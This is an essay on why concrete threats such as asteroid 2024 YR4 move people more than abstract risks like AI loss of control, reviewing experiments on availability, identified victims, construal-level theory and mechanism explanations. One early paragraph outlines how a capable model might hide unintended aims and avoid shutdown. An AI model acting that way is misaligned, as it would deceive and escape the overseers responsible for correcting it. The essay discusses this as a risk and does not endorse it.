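# Why Concrete Threats and Buildable Remedies Are Easier to Act On Than Abstract Risks, and What That Means for Framing AI Risk

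## What makes a danger or a remedy concrete?

Many people who study or practice risk communication believe that the public and governments act more readily against a concrete danger than against an abstract one. An asteroid on a collision course is a rock with an arrival date, and engineers can send a spacecraft to push it aside. Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily correct or stop them. People do not agree on what it would look like or when it would happen, and there is no device that would prevent it.

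The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a very specific danger. A telescope station in Chile found it in late 2024, and it could have hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was roughly 90 metres wide, according to a writer in UnHerd, big enough to destroy a city. NASA's estimate of the chance of a collision rose from 1.3% to 3.1% and then fell to 0.28%, according to TweakTown's *NASA updates the chances on 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth*. NASA (2026) has since ruled out even a collision with the Moon. NASA was already testing a way to deflect asteroids. Its DART spacecraft had rammed the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, and a European probe was arriving in November 2026 to inspect the damage, as Tingley (2026) reported in *Europe unveils 1st close-up views of asteroid Dimorphos after NASA's DART impact*.

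A danger can be extremely concrete and also very unlikely. Quist (2019), in *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, discusses a book by the journalist Bryan Walsh that lists both asteroids and AI among eight existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Quist argues for spending on such risks because the damage would be enormous, even though the chance is low. That reasoning doesn't depend on how easily people can imagine the event. If ease of imagining strongly affects spending in practice, some money is probably going to the wrong places.

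### What people fear from AI

Fears about AI fall into a few categories. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, for example to spread disinformation, attack a bank's computers or get help with a weapon. A proximate harm is one that people already face or expect soon, such as job loss or harm to children. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Existential risk is the worst outcome that misuse or loss of control might cause.

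The argument about loss of control goes roughly like this. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on chosen tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can score well for reasons its developers did not intend, and it may end up with aims nobody chose. Companies then give such models long tasks with little supervision, including research on the next generation of AI. A capable model with the wrong aims would have reason to conceal them and to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would stop it from achieving them. If it were also more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to regain control. Sceptics doubt parts of this argument, particularly that training produces stable aims of this kind and that overseers would fail to notice in time.

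In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Four meanings of "concrete"

Writers on risk use the word for at least four properties, and a danger can have some of them without the others.

Vividness is how easily and in how much detail people can picture the harm. Experience helps a great deal, because people who have seen a flooded street can easily picture another. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that an AI takeover has no such precedent. They are advocates as well as researchers, and want the public to press for AI regulation. They also note that films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* have given everyone pictures of AI out of control, and worry that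 these make the danger seem like fiction. If they are right, picturing a danger vividly does not help much unless people also find it credible.

A mechanism is visible when a lay person can follow the chain of causes from present conditions to the harm. For an asteroid, the chain has one link, an orbit that crosses the Earth's. For ozone loss, it has a few more. Chemicals from spray cans and refrigerators drift upward and release chlorine, the chlorine destroys ozone, and more ultraviolet light reaches people's skin. The chain for AI is longer, and one of its links is that AI could speed up the building of better AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think this link is especially hard to grasp because people, even highly educated ones, underestimate compound growth. Something that doubles every three months is sixteen times larger after a year, and few people guess that high.

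A buildable remedy is a specific device, project or procedure that someone can fund, build and check. Examples include a spacecraft that deflects an asteroid and a substitute chemical for refrigerators. A promise by companies to hold back is not a buildable remedy, although equipment for checking whether they keep it might be.

A visible object is a site or machine, connected with the danger, that people can point to, protest against or regulate. AI had few of these until companies began building data centres near people's homes. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, said in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) that public acceptance of AI is tested once it has "a physical address".

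People's general view of AI does not seem to explain why they oppose a concrete object like a local data centre. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports a mid-2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at nearly the same rate, 64% and 60% respectively.

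Here is how four dangers compare. The entries are rough judgements about what a lay person could picture or follow.

| Danger | Vivid harm | Visible mechanism | Buildable remedy | Visible object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes: a destroyed city | Yes: two orbits cross | Yes: a spacecraft that rams the rock | Yes: the rock itself, through a telescope |
| Ozone loss | Partly: skin cancer, maps of a "hole" in the sky | Yes, in a few steps | Yes: substitute chemicals | Yes: spray cans and refrigerators |
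| Climate change | Partly: floods and heatwaves, though these also happened before | Partly: the gases trap heat, but the path from one car to one flood is long | Partly: many devices, none enough alone | Yes: power stations, pipelines |
| Loss of control of AI | No agreed picture | Disputed, with a step that depends on compound growth | Partly: tests and monitoring tools, which nobody has shown to be enough | Partly: data centres and chips, which also serve harmless uses |

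Some of these entries would have been different at another time. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) observed that in many regions, few people had yet experienced serious consequences of climate change themselves. That is less true now. Climate change has become more concrete without any change in the underlying physics, and the same could happen with AI risk.

### Four outcomes

"Getting people to act" is as vague a phrase as "concrete". A warning can have at least four results, which researchers measure in different ways.

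Worry is a feeling that a survey can measure with one question, and stated policy support is what people tell a pollster they would back. Respondents can express either without giving anything up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if that meant slower development.

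Whether people give money or effort is a stricter measure. This includes donations, attendance at public meetings, calls to a legislator's office and government funding. The last outcome is the passage of a law, where public feeling is only one of many influences. A bill needs sponsors, committee time, votes and a signature. California's governor, for instance, vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers legally liable for misuse of their models, as the writer in UnHerd noted.

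Different dangers also require different responses. Asteroid defence has mostly needed funding, while protecting the ozone layer needed rules that bound chemical companies in many countries. A message that is very good at raising donations could therefore help fund a telescope but do almost nothing to secure a treaty.

### Salience

Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about, as distinct from whether they agree it is a problem. It largely explains how 86% of the public can favour something that does not happen.

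The two measures are far apart on AI. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by EconoTimes, 85% of American adults named the economy among the most important issues in their vote and 35% named AI. Respondents could name several issues, so the 35% may overstate how many would base their vote on AI. Only 6% of the senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI and data centres among voters' top three issues.

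A politician can lose votes by passing a popular law if its opponents care about it more than its supporters do. Suppose that 86% of voters favour a safety law and 9% oppose it, as in the Quinnipiac poll. Suppose also, for illustration, that 2% of the supporters and half of the opponents would change their vote over it. Passing the law would win the politician 1.7 points of the vote and lose 4.5, so it would make more sense to express concern and do nothing.

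Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions settle the policy, which gives the technology lobby a good deal of room to influence it. They hope campaigns can raise salience, and they cite historical work on nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. That is encouraging, but the number of successes is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups tried and failed.

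### A hypothesis and its rivals

The popular form of the claim appears in Scientific American's *Reducing Climate Change by Making It Less Abstract*: "Abstract information often leads to wondering and thinking, but no action." On this view, concrete information carries urgency. Weber made a more modest claim. She wrote that climate risk fails to provoke a strong gut reaction because it is delayed, abstract and statistical, and she suggested simulating what warming would do to places people value. Her claim is about worry rather than action, so it could be true even if the popular one is false. Four meanings of "concrete" and four outcomes give sixteen possible claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

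"Concrete threats get action" is therefore a hypothesis, and it has serious competitors:

- Cost. Deflecting an asteroid takes a spacecraft or two. Stopping climate change means rebuilding the energy supply of every country.
- Opposing interests. No industry makes money from asteroids. Oil companies and AI developers have a great deal to lose from strict rules, and they can afford lobbyists.
- Who suffers. Voters may care more about harm to themselves and their children than about harm to foreigners or to people not yet born.
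- Timing. People attend far more to immediate threats than to distant ones, as a commentator in Claims Journal (2013) argued about climate change.
- Someone to blame. The same commentator thought that terrorism provokes outrage because it has a perpetrator, and that climate change has no obvious one. This cannot be a requirement for action, since asteroids have no perpetrator either and governments have still paid to deflect one.
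- Expert agreement. Astronomers agree about how a rock moves. AI researchers disagree about loss of control. A government that funds only the first may be responding to the quality of the evidence, with imagery playing little part.

These explanations are hard to separate using historical cases, because the concrete dangers were often also cheaper to fix. The response to ozone loss could have been faster than the response to climate change because ozone loss had a simpler mechanism, or because it had fewer companies to regulate and a cheaper remedy.

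A fair test of whether concrete dangers are easier to act on has to define "concrete" before looking at which campaigns succeeded. It also has to look for vivid dangers that governments neglected and dull ones that they dealt with. Trippenbach and colleagues consider an awkward case, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion although it depicted a full nuclear war, something that had never happened. They reply that Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the firebombed cities of the Second World War had made the subject familiar. They may well be right, but almost any successful campaign has some precedent in living memory, so a hypothesis that can explain every success this way predicts very little.

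### Reading the experiments

Unlike historical cases, experiments can isolate the effect of describing a danger concretely. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a concrete or an abstract description of the same danger, with its probability and severity held constant. Any reliable difference between the groups then comes from the description.

Psychologists usually report the size of that difference as an effect size, d:

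d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If people rate their worry from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a concrete description that raises average worry by 0.3 points has a d of 0.2, which is small by convention. A rise of 1.2 points gives a d of 0.8, which is large. If one person is picked at random from each group and scores follow the usual bell curve, the reader of the concrete version is the more worried of the two about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 71% of the time when d is 0.8. Chance alone would give 50%.

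Detecting a small effect takes a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 at the usual statistical threshold, a researcher needs nearly 400 people in each group, compared with about 26 for a d of 0.8. A study with 30 people per group will usually miss a small effect. When it does find one, it probably overestimates its size, because only an unusually large difference would pass the threshold. Journals have also tended to prefer positive results, so a published literature full of small studies can make a weak or nonexistent effect look strong.

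Registered reports are a remedy for this. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Reviewers judge the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. A null result is then as likely to be published as a positive one, and the researchers cannot quietly swap in whichever outcome happened to work. A large registered report that finds no effect should usually count for more than several small older studies that found one.

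## Does a danger that is easy to picture seem more likely and more worth preventing?

The usual explanation for why vivid dangers get more attention than dull ones is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People rarely have statistics on how common or likely something is, so they judge by how easily they can remember or imagine an example. This usually works, because common things are generally easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

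In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people lists of names. A list might have 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse. Of the 99 people who then judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

The same thing seems to happen with dangers. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter by an early proponent of the view that AI could cause human extinction, describes a study that counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. People's errors about how often each cause kills correlated with the papers' selective coverage at 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of the influence could run the other way, since editors presumably print stories about what their readers already fear.

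Availability can also make people worry too little. Yudkowsky notes that people turn down flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and quotes a 1962 study that found residents of flood plains to be "very much prisoners of their experience". Managers seemed to think that losses larger than those from the worst recent flood were not worth considering. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, since nobody can remember one.

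### Imagining a disease

People who have lived through a flood both know more about floods and find them easier to picture, so their judgments can't be used to tell which of the two makes a flood seem more likely. Asking people to imagine an event comes closer to separating them, because imagining provides no new facts. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment done before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more inclined to predict that he would win than students who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Other researchers had already found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, but explaining might have this effect by supplying reasons. Carroll wanted to show that ease of imagining could be enough.

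*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) reprints a 1985 experiment that tested whether the effect of imagining a disease depends on how easy its symptoms are to picture. The researchers told 120 female students about a disease supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that most people have had (low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches). Others read about symptoms that are much harder to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Half of each group only read the description, while the other half also imagined a three-week bout of the disease and wrote about what it would be like. All the students then rated their own chance of catching it on a ten-point scale.

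Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about those symptoms. Imagining symptoms that were hard to picture made the disease seem less likely. Apparently the students took their difficulty in picturing the illness as a sign that they would not get it.

The students who only read the symptoms are important to the design because headaches are common, so it would be fairly reasonable to think that a disease that causes them is easier to catch than one that inflames the liver. Comparing students who read the same symptoms controls for this difference. However, with only about 30 students in each group, the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

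Asking the public to imagine an unfamiliar catastrophe in order to raise concern could therefore backfire, because people who try and fail may come away less worried than before. Loss of control of AI may be such a case, since there is no agreed picture of it, although a finding about an inflamed liver may not apply to an AI takeover.

The disease experiment measured only judged likelihood, not behaviour. Sherman and colleagues cite earlier work in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it. A purchase is stronger evidence than a rating, but the finding may not apply to preventing disasters. Imagining a pleasant evening of television makes people want it, and people who imagine a disaster may prefer to think about something else.

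### When a part costs more than the whole

In 1993, Eric Johnson, John Hershey, Jacqueline Meszaros and Howard Kunreuther asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. People offered cover against death from terrorism would pay $14.12 on average, while those offered cover against death from any cause would pay $12.03.

These prices don't make sense together. The policy for any cause pays out after a terrorist attack, and it also pays out after an engine failure, a pilot's mistake or a storm:

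P(death from any cause) = P(death from terrorism) + P(death from anything else)

The last term cannot be negative, so the chance of dying from terrorism cannot exceed the chance of dying at all. An insurer with no profit or expenses would charge the probability of death multiplied by the payout. At that rate, $14.12 corresponds to about a 1 in 7,100 chance of being killed by terrorists, while $12.03 corresponds to about a 1 in 8,300 chance of dying from any cause.

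Each person in the experiment priced only one policy, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the policies were assigned at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs about flying. People probably offered more for the terrorism policy because "terrorism" calls up a scene, while "any cause" does not. They may have been paying to relieve dread rather than estimating a probability. Even so, the broader policy covers the same dreaded event, so it should have been worth at least as much to them. The payments were hypothetical and the gap was about two dollars, so this is good evidence of incoherence but much weaker evidence of how much extra people would really spend.

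The same researchers found the effect even when the wording was not especially vivid. People would pay more for a policy that covered hospital treatment for any disease or accident than for one that covered it for any reason. Naming the main parts of a category seems to help people think of examples they would otherwise have missed, and this may be a large part of what makes a description feel concrete.

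A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second. Critics think many readers take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and people make the mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description.

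That objection is weaker against another of their examples. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The first event includes the second, and no reader would take "somewhere in North America" to exclude California, yet the typical estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the earthquake flood.

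Anyone who describes a future danger in detail runs into this problem. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones did. The whole scenario has a 33% chance of coming true:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Readers may well find a step-by-step scenario more believable than a statement of its ending alone, because each step gives them a reason to expect the next. The ending might be more likely than the full scenario, since other routes could lead to it, but the added detail doesn't make it more likely.

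Professional insurers may also be influenced by availability. According to Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, insurers before September 2001 typically covered terrorism along with almost every other cause of loss, and thought it too improbable to affect their premiums. After the attacks, terrorism cover became very expensive. Availability may have contributed to the increase, but the attacks were also evidence that losses on that scale could happen, so an insurer with perfect judgement would have raised its prices too.

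### One child or many

Charities have long believed that people give more to help one identified person than many anonymous ones, which psychologists call the identified victim effect. In one famous anecdote, the American public sent more than $700,000 in 1987 for a child known as Baby Jessica, who had fallen down a well in Texas.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the experiment that campaigners probably cite most. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, while others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. People who saw the girl gave an average of $2.83 and those who saw the statistics gave $1.17, an effect size (d) of nearly 0.9.

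The researchers also taught half of the participants about the effect before asking them to donate. This lowered gifts to the girl to $1.36 but left gifts in response to the statistics about the same, at $1.26.

It was never entirely clear that vividness was responsible. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes, including vividness, but proportion had better support. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions, and a single identified victim is 100% of the group that needs saving. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with letters asking for money to build a house for a needy family. Donors gave more if the letter said that the charity had already selected the family than if it said that the charity would select one later. Neither letter identified the family, so donors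 had nobody to picture.

Larger tests have found little support for the identifiable victim effect. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the Pennsylvania experiment in modified form and found no support for it. According to the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in a public atlas of replications, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations in that study, with a plausible range of up to 0.3%, which corresponds to a d of only about 0.1.

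Also in 2024, Majumder and colleagues repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who had found that identifying details increase donations for a single victim but not for a group. The original had 120 participants. The new study had 2,003 American participants, of whom 1,835 remained after planned exclusions. Participants read about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless someone raised $500,000 for a drug. Some also saw names, ages and photographs. All of them then said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details detectably affected donations, distress, sympathy or people's sense of responsibility.

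Hypothetical donations are a poor test of generosity, but the 2005 experiment also used them and still found the effect. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 22 experiments had already found an average correlation of just 0.05 between identifying the victim and giving. In the largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to allow for journals' preference for positive results, they found almost no effect.

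This is compatible with the $700,000 that Baby Jessica received, because the anecdotes come from cases that became famous. Charities publish photographs of many children every year, and most of those children do not receive that much. Baby Jessica also had constant news coverage, an urgent deadline and rescuers who knew exactly what they had to dig, and any of these could have mattered more than her name and face.

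### Does distance make a danger abstract?

Construal-level theory is a popular explanation for why people neglect long-term risks. According to the theory, people think about things more abstractly the more distant they seem, whether in time, space, social similarity or likelihood. For example, people think of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but when the wedding is tomorrow, they think about what to wear and how to get there. The theory would predict that people think very abstractly about a catastrophe that is improbable and decades away.

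The theory rests on hundreds of published experiments. Many use a questionnaire that lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope had 32 people imagine doing such things either tomorrow or next year. The group that imagined next year chose the abstract descriptions more often (d = 0.92).

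*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger test. It is a registered report with 11,775 participants, recruited by 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The researchers repeated the 1998 experiment on time and a 2006 experiment on space, and designed two similar experiments on likelihood and social distance. In the table, a positive d means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

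| Distance | Close and distant versions | Original d | d in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow, or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new flat near one's own city, or near a far-off one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | A friend with a 95% chance of moving house, or a 5% chance | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Social | A person like oneself, or unlike | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

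The effect of time was less than a tenth of its original size. On average, people who imagined next year chose about a third of one extra abstract description out of 19. The estimated effects of space and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero.

The effect of social distance fell to 0.006 once Calderon and colleagues accounted for a flaw in the questionnaire. Before that, it appeared to be the reverse of what was predicted, because people tend to find the abstract descriptions more flattering ("securing the house" sounds more responsible than turning a key) and they describe people like themselves in more flattering terms.

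Calderon and colleagues calculated that the typical earlier experiment had 70 participants and could reliably detect only a d of 0.68 or more. Detecting a d of 0.08 would take almost 5,000 people. If the true effects are that small, the earlier positive results must be mostly due to luck, selective publication or flexible analysis. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to reproduce the effect of likelihood, and *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, covers new attempts to replicate 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory, of which 19 failed.

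Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the 2026 test included many inattentive participants and people answering in a language that was not their own. They also criticised the translations and argued that some of the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new replication both showed an effect of time.

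About 17% of participants failed a question on what they had been asked to imagine. But if 17% had ignored the instructions completely, an effect of 0.92 should have shrunk only to about 0.76, not to 0.08. When Calderon and colleagues excluded those who failed, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although its range then just included zero. They also did not find that results varied by country or language.

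The reply's objection to the manipulation checks is stronger. Participants rated the distances used in an experiment other than their own. Their ratings confirm that next year feels further away than tomorrow, but they don't show that participants kept the distance in mind while they answered. The questionnaire also captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. Supporters are working on better tests, such as the design in *A case study for optimizing research paradigms*, in which the same person describes both near and distant events. A small effect of time could plausibly survive, but there is much less reason to expect an effect of likelihood, the kind of distance that matters most for rare catastrophes.

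### Which explanations survive

Availability seems most likely to hold up. The finding that people will pay more for a specific part than for the whole is hard to explain unless descriptions affect how large a danger seems. The disease experiment fits with this, but a large registered replication would be more useful than further citations of it. Both findings concern what people judge likely or say they would pay, so they don't show that governments spend more on dangers voters can picture.

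Charities and advocates should no longer treat the identified victim effect as a general rule. A particular photograph might still work well for a charity, but the charity should test that rather than assume it. Advocates who illustrate AI risk with an individual victim cannot count on larger donations. Whether donors respond to a well-described project is a separate question.

Unless better evidence appears, we should drop the claim that people neglect distant risks because distance makes them think abstractly. People may still care less about what happens in fifty years because they are impatient, expect someone else to deal with it, or doubt the forecast. Making the forecast more vivid would not obviously fix any of these. The 2026 results barely affect Weber's argument that climate change fails to provoke a gut reaction, because she also based it on people's lack of direct experience,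 which doesn't depend on construal-level theory.

Frey and Eagly suggested in 1993 that vivid language makes an argument harder to follow because it sets off imagery that has little to do with the argument. Other researchers have found that people remember vivid messages better, which doesn't fit easily with that explanation. A story about a rogue AI could both distract readers from the argument and be easier to remember, which is one reason to test such stories on readers, as researchers have since done.

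## Does explaining how a harm would happen change minds?

People can picture a flooded street without knowing why the sea is rising. Learning the cause might itself persuade them, particularly when a danger is hard to picture. Psychologists have mostly tested this on climate change, whose mechanism is well established and can be explained in a paragraph. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground. The ground gives off infrared light, and carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb much of it, so the heat takes longer to escape into space. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide, which warms the planet.

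Across five experiments in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark found that virtually no Americans knew the basic mechanism of climate change. After 2 to 45 minutes of instruction, people understood it much better and were more willing to accept that climate change is real and that humans are causing it. Both gains were still detectable about five weeks later. Acceptance rose among conservatives as well as liberals, which is encouraging because many psychologists expect people to reject facts that threaten their politics.

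It is less clear that the mechanism itself was responsible. In a sixth experiment, people who read only seven relevant statistics also became more accepting, and in a seventh, misleading statistics made people less accepting. Perhaps people just respond to any evidence that seems to come from a reliable source.

### Causes against consequences

In *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, Taube, Ranney and colleagues report four further studies with 845 participants in total. The studies tested Ranney's own earlier finding and did not support it very well.

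In one experiment, 178 people, nearly all native German speakers, read either the original 400-word explanation, a simpler version that compared the atmosphere to a greenhouse, or an unrelated text. Readers of the original explanation scored 4.57 out of 9 on a test of the mechanism, compared with 2.17 for readers of the unrelated text. But the two groups' acceptance of human-caused climate change was almost identical, at 7.00 and 6.97 on a nine-point scale (d of about 0.03). With only 50 to 70 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a d of 0.2.

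The next experiment is more useful because it compared explaining causes with describing harms. In it, 219 people watched a four-minute video about the mechanism of climate change, a video about its consequences in Germany and Bangladesh, or no video.

| Group | Knowledge of the mechanism afterwards (out of 9) | Change in acceptance (nine-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism video | 6.09 | +0.20 |
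| Consequences video | 2.93 | +0.21 |
| No video | 2.37 | +0.03 |

People who watched the consequences video learned almost nothing about the mechanism, yet their acceptance rose just as much. The two videos differed in style as well as content, and both made clear that humans are responsible for warming. Some viewers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The differences between the three groups' changes could also be due to chance.

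According to Taube and colleagues, one replication from a separate laboratory, by Susan Joslyn and Raoni Demnitz, found that an adapted version of the explanation increased how much people would contribute to a climate cause, with the largest effect among conservatives.

Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020), in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, also concluded that explaining the mechanism persuades people, especially conservatives. Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In their first experiment, 140 people read about the mechanism, read about the consequences, or read nothing. Average belief in global warming afterwards was highest among those who read nothing, at 6.00 out of 7, compared with 5.91 for those who read about the mechanism and 5.79 for those who read about the consequences. Differences this small could easily have arisen by chance.

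The positive result comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into two steps and multiplies them:

indirect effect = (effect of the text on understanding) × (relationship between understanding and belief)

The first step is sound because the researchers assigned the texts at random, but the second is only a correlation. People who said that the text had changed their understanding also believed more strongly in global warming, but they may have been more open to the idea beforehand. Rotman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that some participants wrote that they had not wasted their time on "propaganda", and a campaign presumably most needs to reach people like them.

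The correlation was much stronger among conservatives. Among the more conservative participants, each extra point of self-reported change in understanding went with about half a point more belief in global warming, compared with almost none among the more liberal ones. Liberals already believed in global warming, so their belief could not rise much.

In a later experiment in the same paper, 92 people watched a video about either the causes or the consequences of global warming, and six weeks later they could donate part of their pay to a carbon-offset programme. Those who believed more strongly in global warming were more likely to donate. Here too, the evidence that the mechanism video led to donations depends on a chain of correlations, this time with an extra step.

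Outside an experiment, people also have to choose to listen. When Taube and colleagues offered 269 Americans a choice of no video or an explanatory video lasting one to five minutes, the average choice was about two minutes. People who already cared about the environment tended to choose longer videos, although the evidence for this was weak.

### The illusion of understanding

Explanations may matter partly because people greatly overestimate how much they already understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their study, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,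 and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The same thing happens with climate change. In the international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of participants initially said they could explain climate change. When the researchers gave them three definitions and three explanations to choose from, only about 41% identified the correct ones.

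In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that people might hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. They asked 198 Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Afterward, participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, views moved slightly toward neutral, from an average distance of 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3. In a second experiment, listing reasons for a view did not moderate it.

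In their third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against a policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had tried to explain the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons for their views. If that result were reliable, campaigners would lose donations by making supporters think carefully about how a policy works.

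Asking people to explain a policy probably doesn't reliably moderate their views. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) registered their plans in advance and repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again said they understood less after trying to explain, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who described their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions.

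So the illusion of understanding seems real, but exposing it does not reliably change people's minds. When people become less confident after trying to explain something, the reason may not be that they noticed particular gaps in their knowledge. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Budge and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing also lowers people's confidence that they understand unrelated things.

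All these experiments asked people to produce an explanation, but a campaign normally supplies one, which could make the illusion worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites research suggesting that people who watch online explainer videos are especially likely to overestimate what they have learned. A campaign that measures success by how many viewers say they now understand AI risk may therefore be measuring the illusion, and a short test of their understanding would be a better measure.

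### Explaining how AI could cause a catastrophe

There is much less evidence about AI. In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a pilot study in which 28 machine-learning researchers read or watched introductions to AI risk and rated them. The researchers tended to prefer technical material written for their own field over more philosophical arguments.

This is a useful hint for anyone writing for that audience, but it doesn't show whether causal explanations persuade. The introductions differed in author, length and style as well as in how fully they explained the mechanism. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, not whether it changed their minds, and no comparison group read something unrelated. AI models have also improved greatly since 2022, so some steps in the argument that seemed speculative then may seem ordinary now, and the ratings could be quite different.

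The climate experiments are only a rough guide to what a better study would find. Physicists agree about how greenhouse gases trap heat, so people who understand the mechanism better have more reason to believe in it. The argument about loss of control has disputed steps, such as whether training gives models stable aims, so someone who understands it better might accept it or might find the step they think fails. Explaining the argument would make their opinion better informed in either case, but it might not persuade them.

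Ranney and Clark could mark people's explanations of global warming against accepted physics. AI risk also has no agreed account of that kind, so a researcher could check whether readers had followed the argument, but not whether they had reached the right conclusion about it.

### When people believe the wrong mechanism

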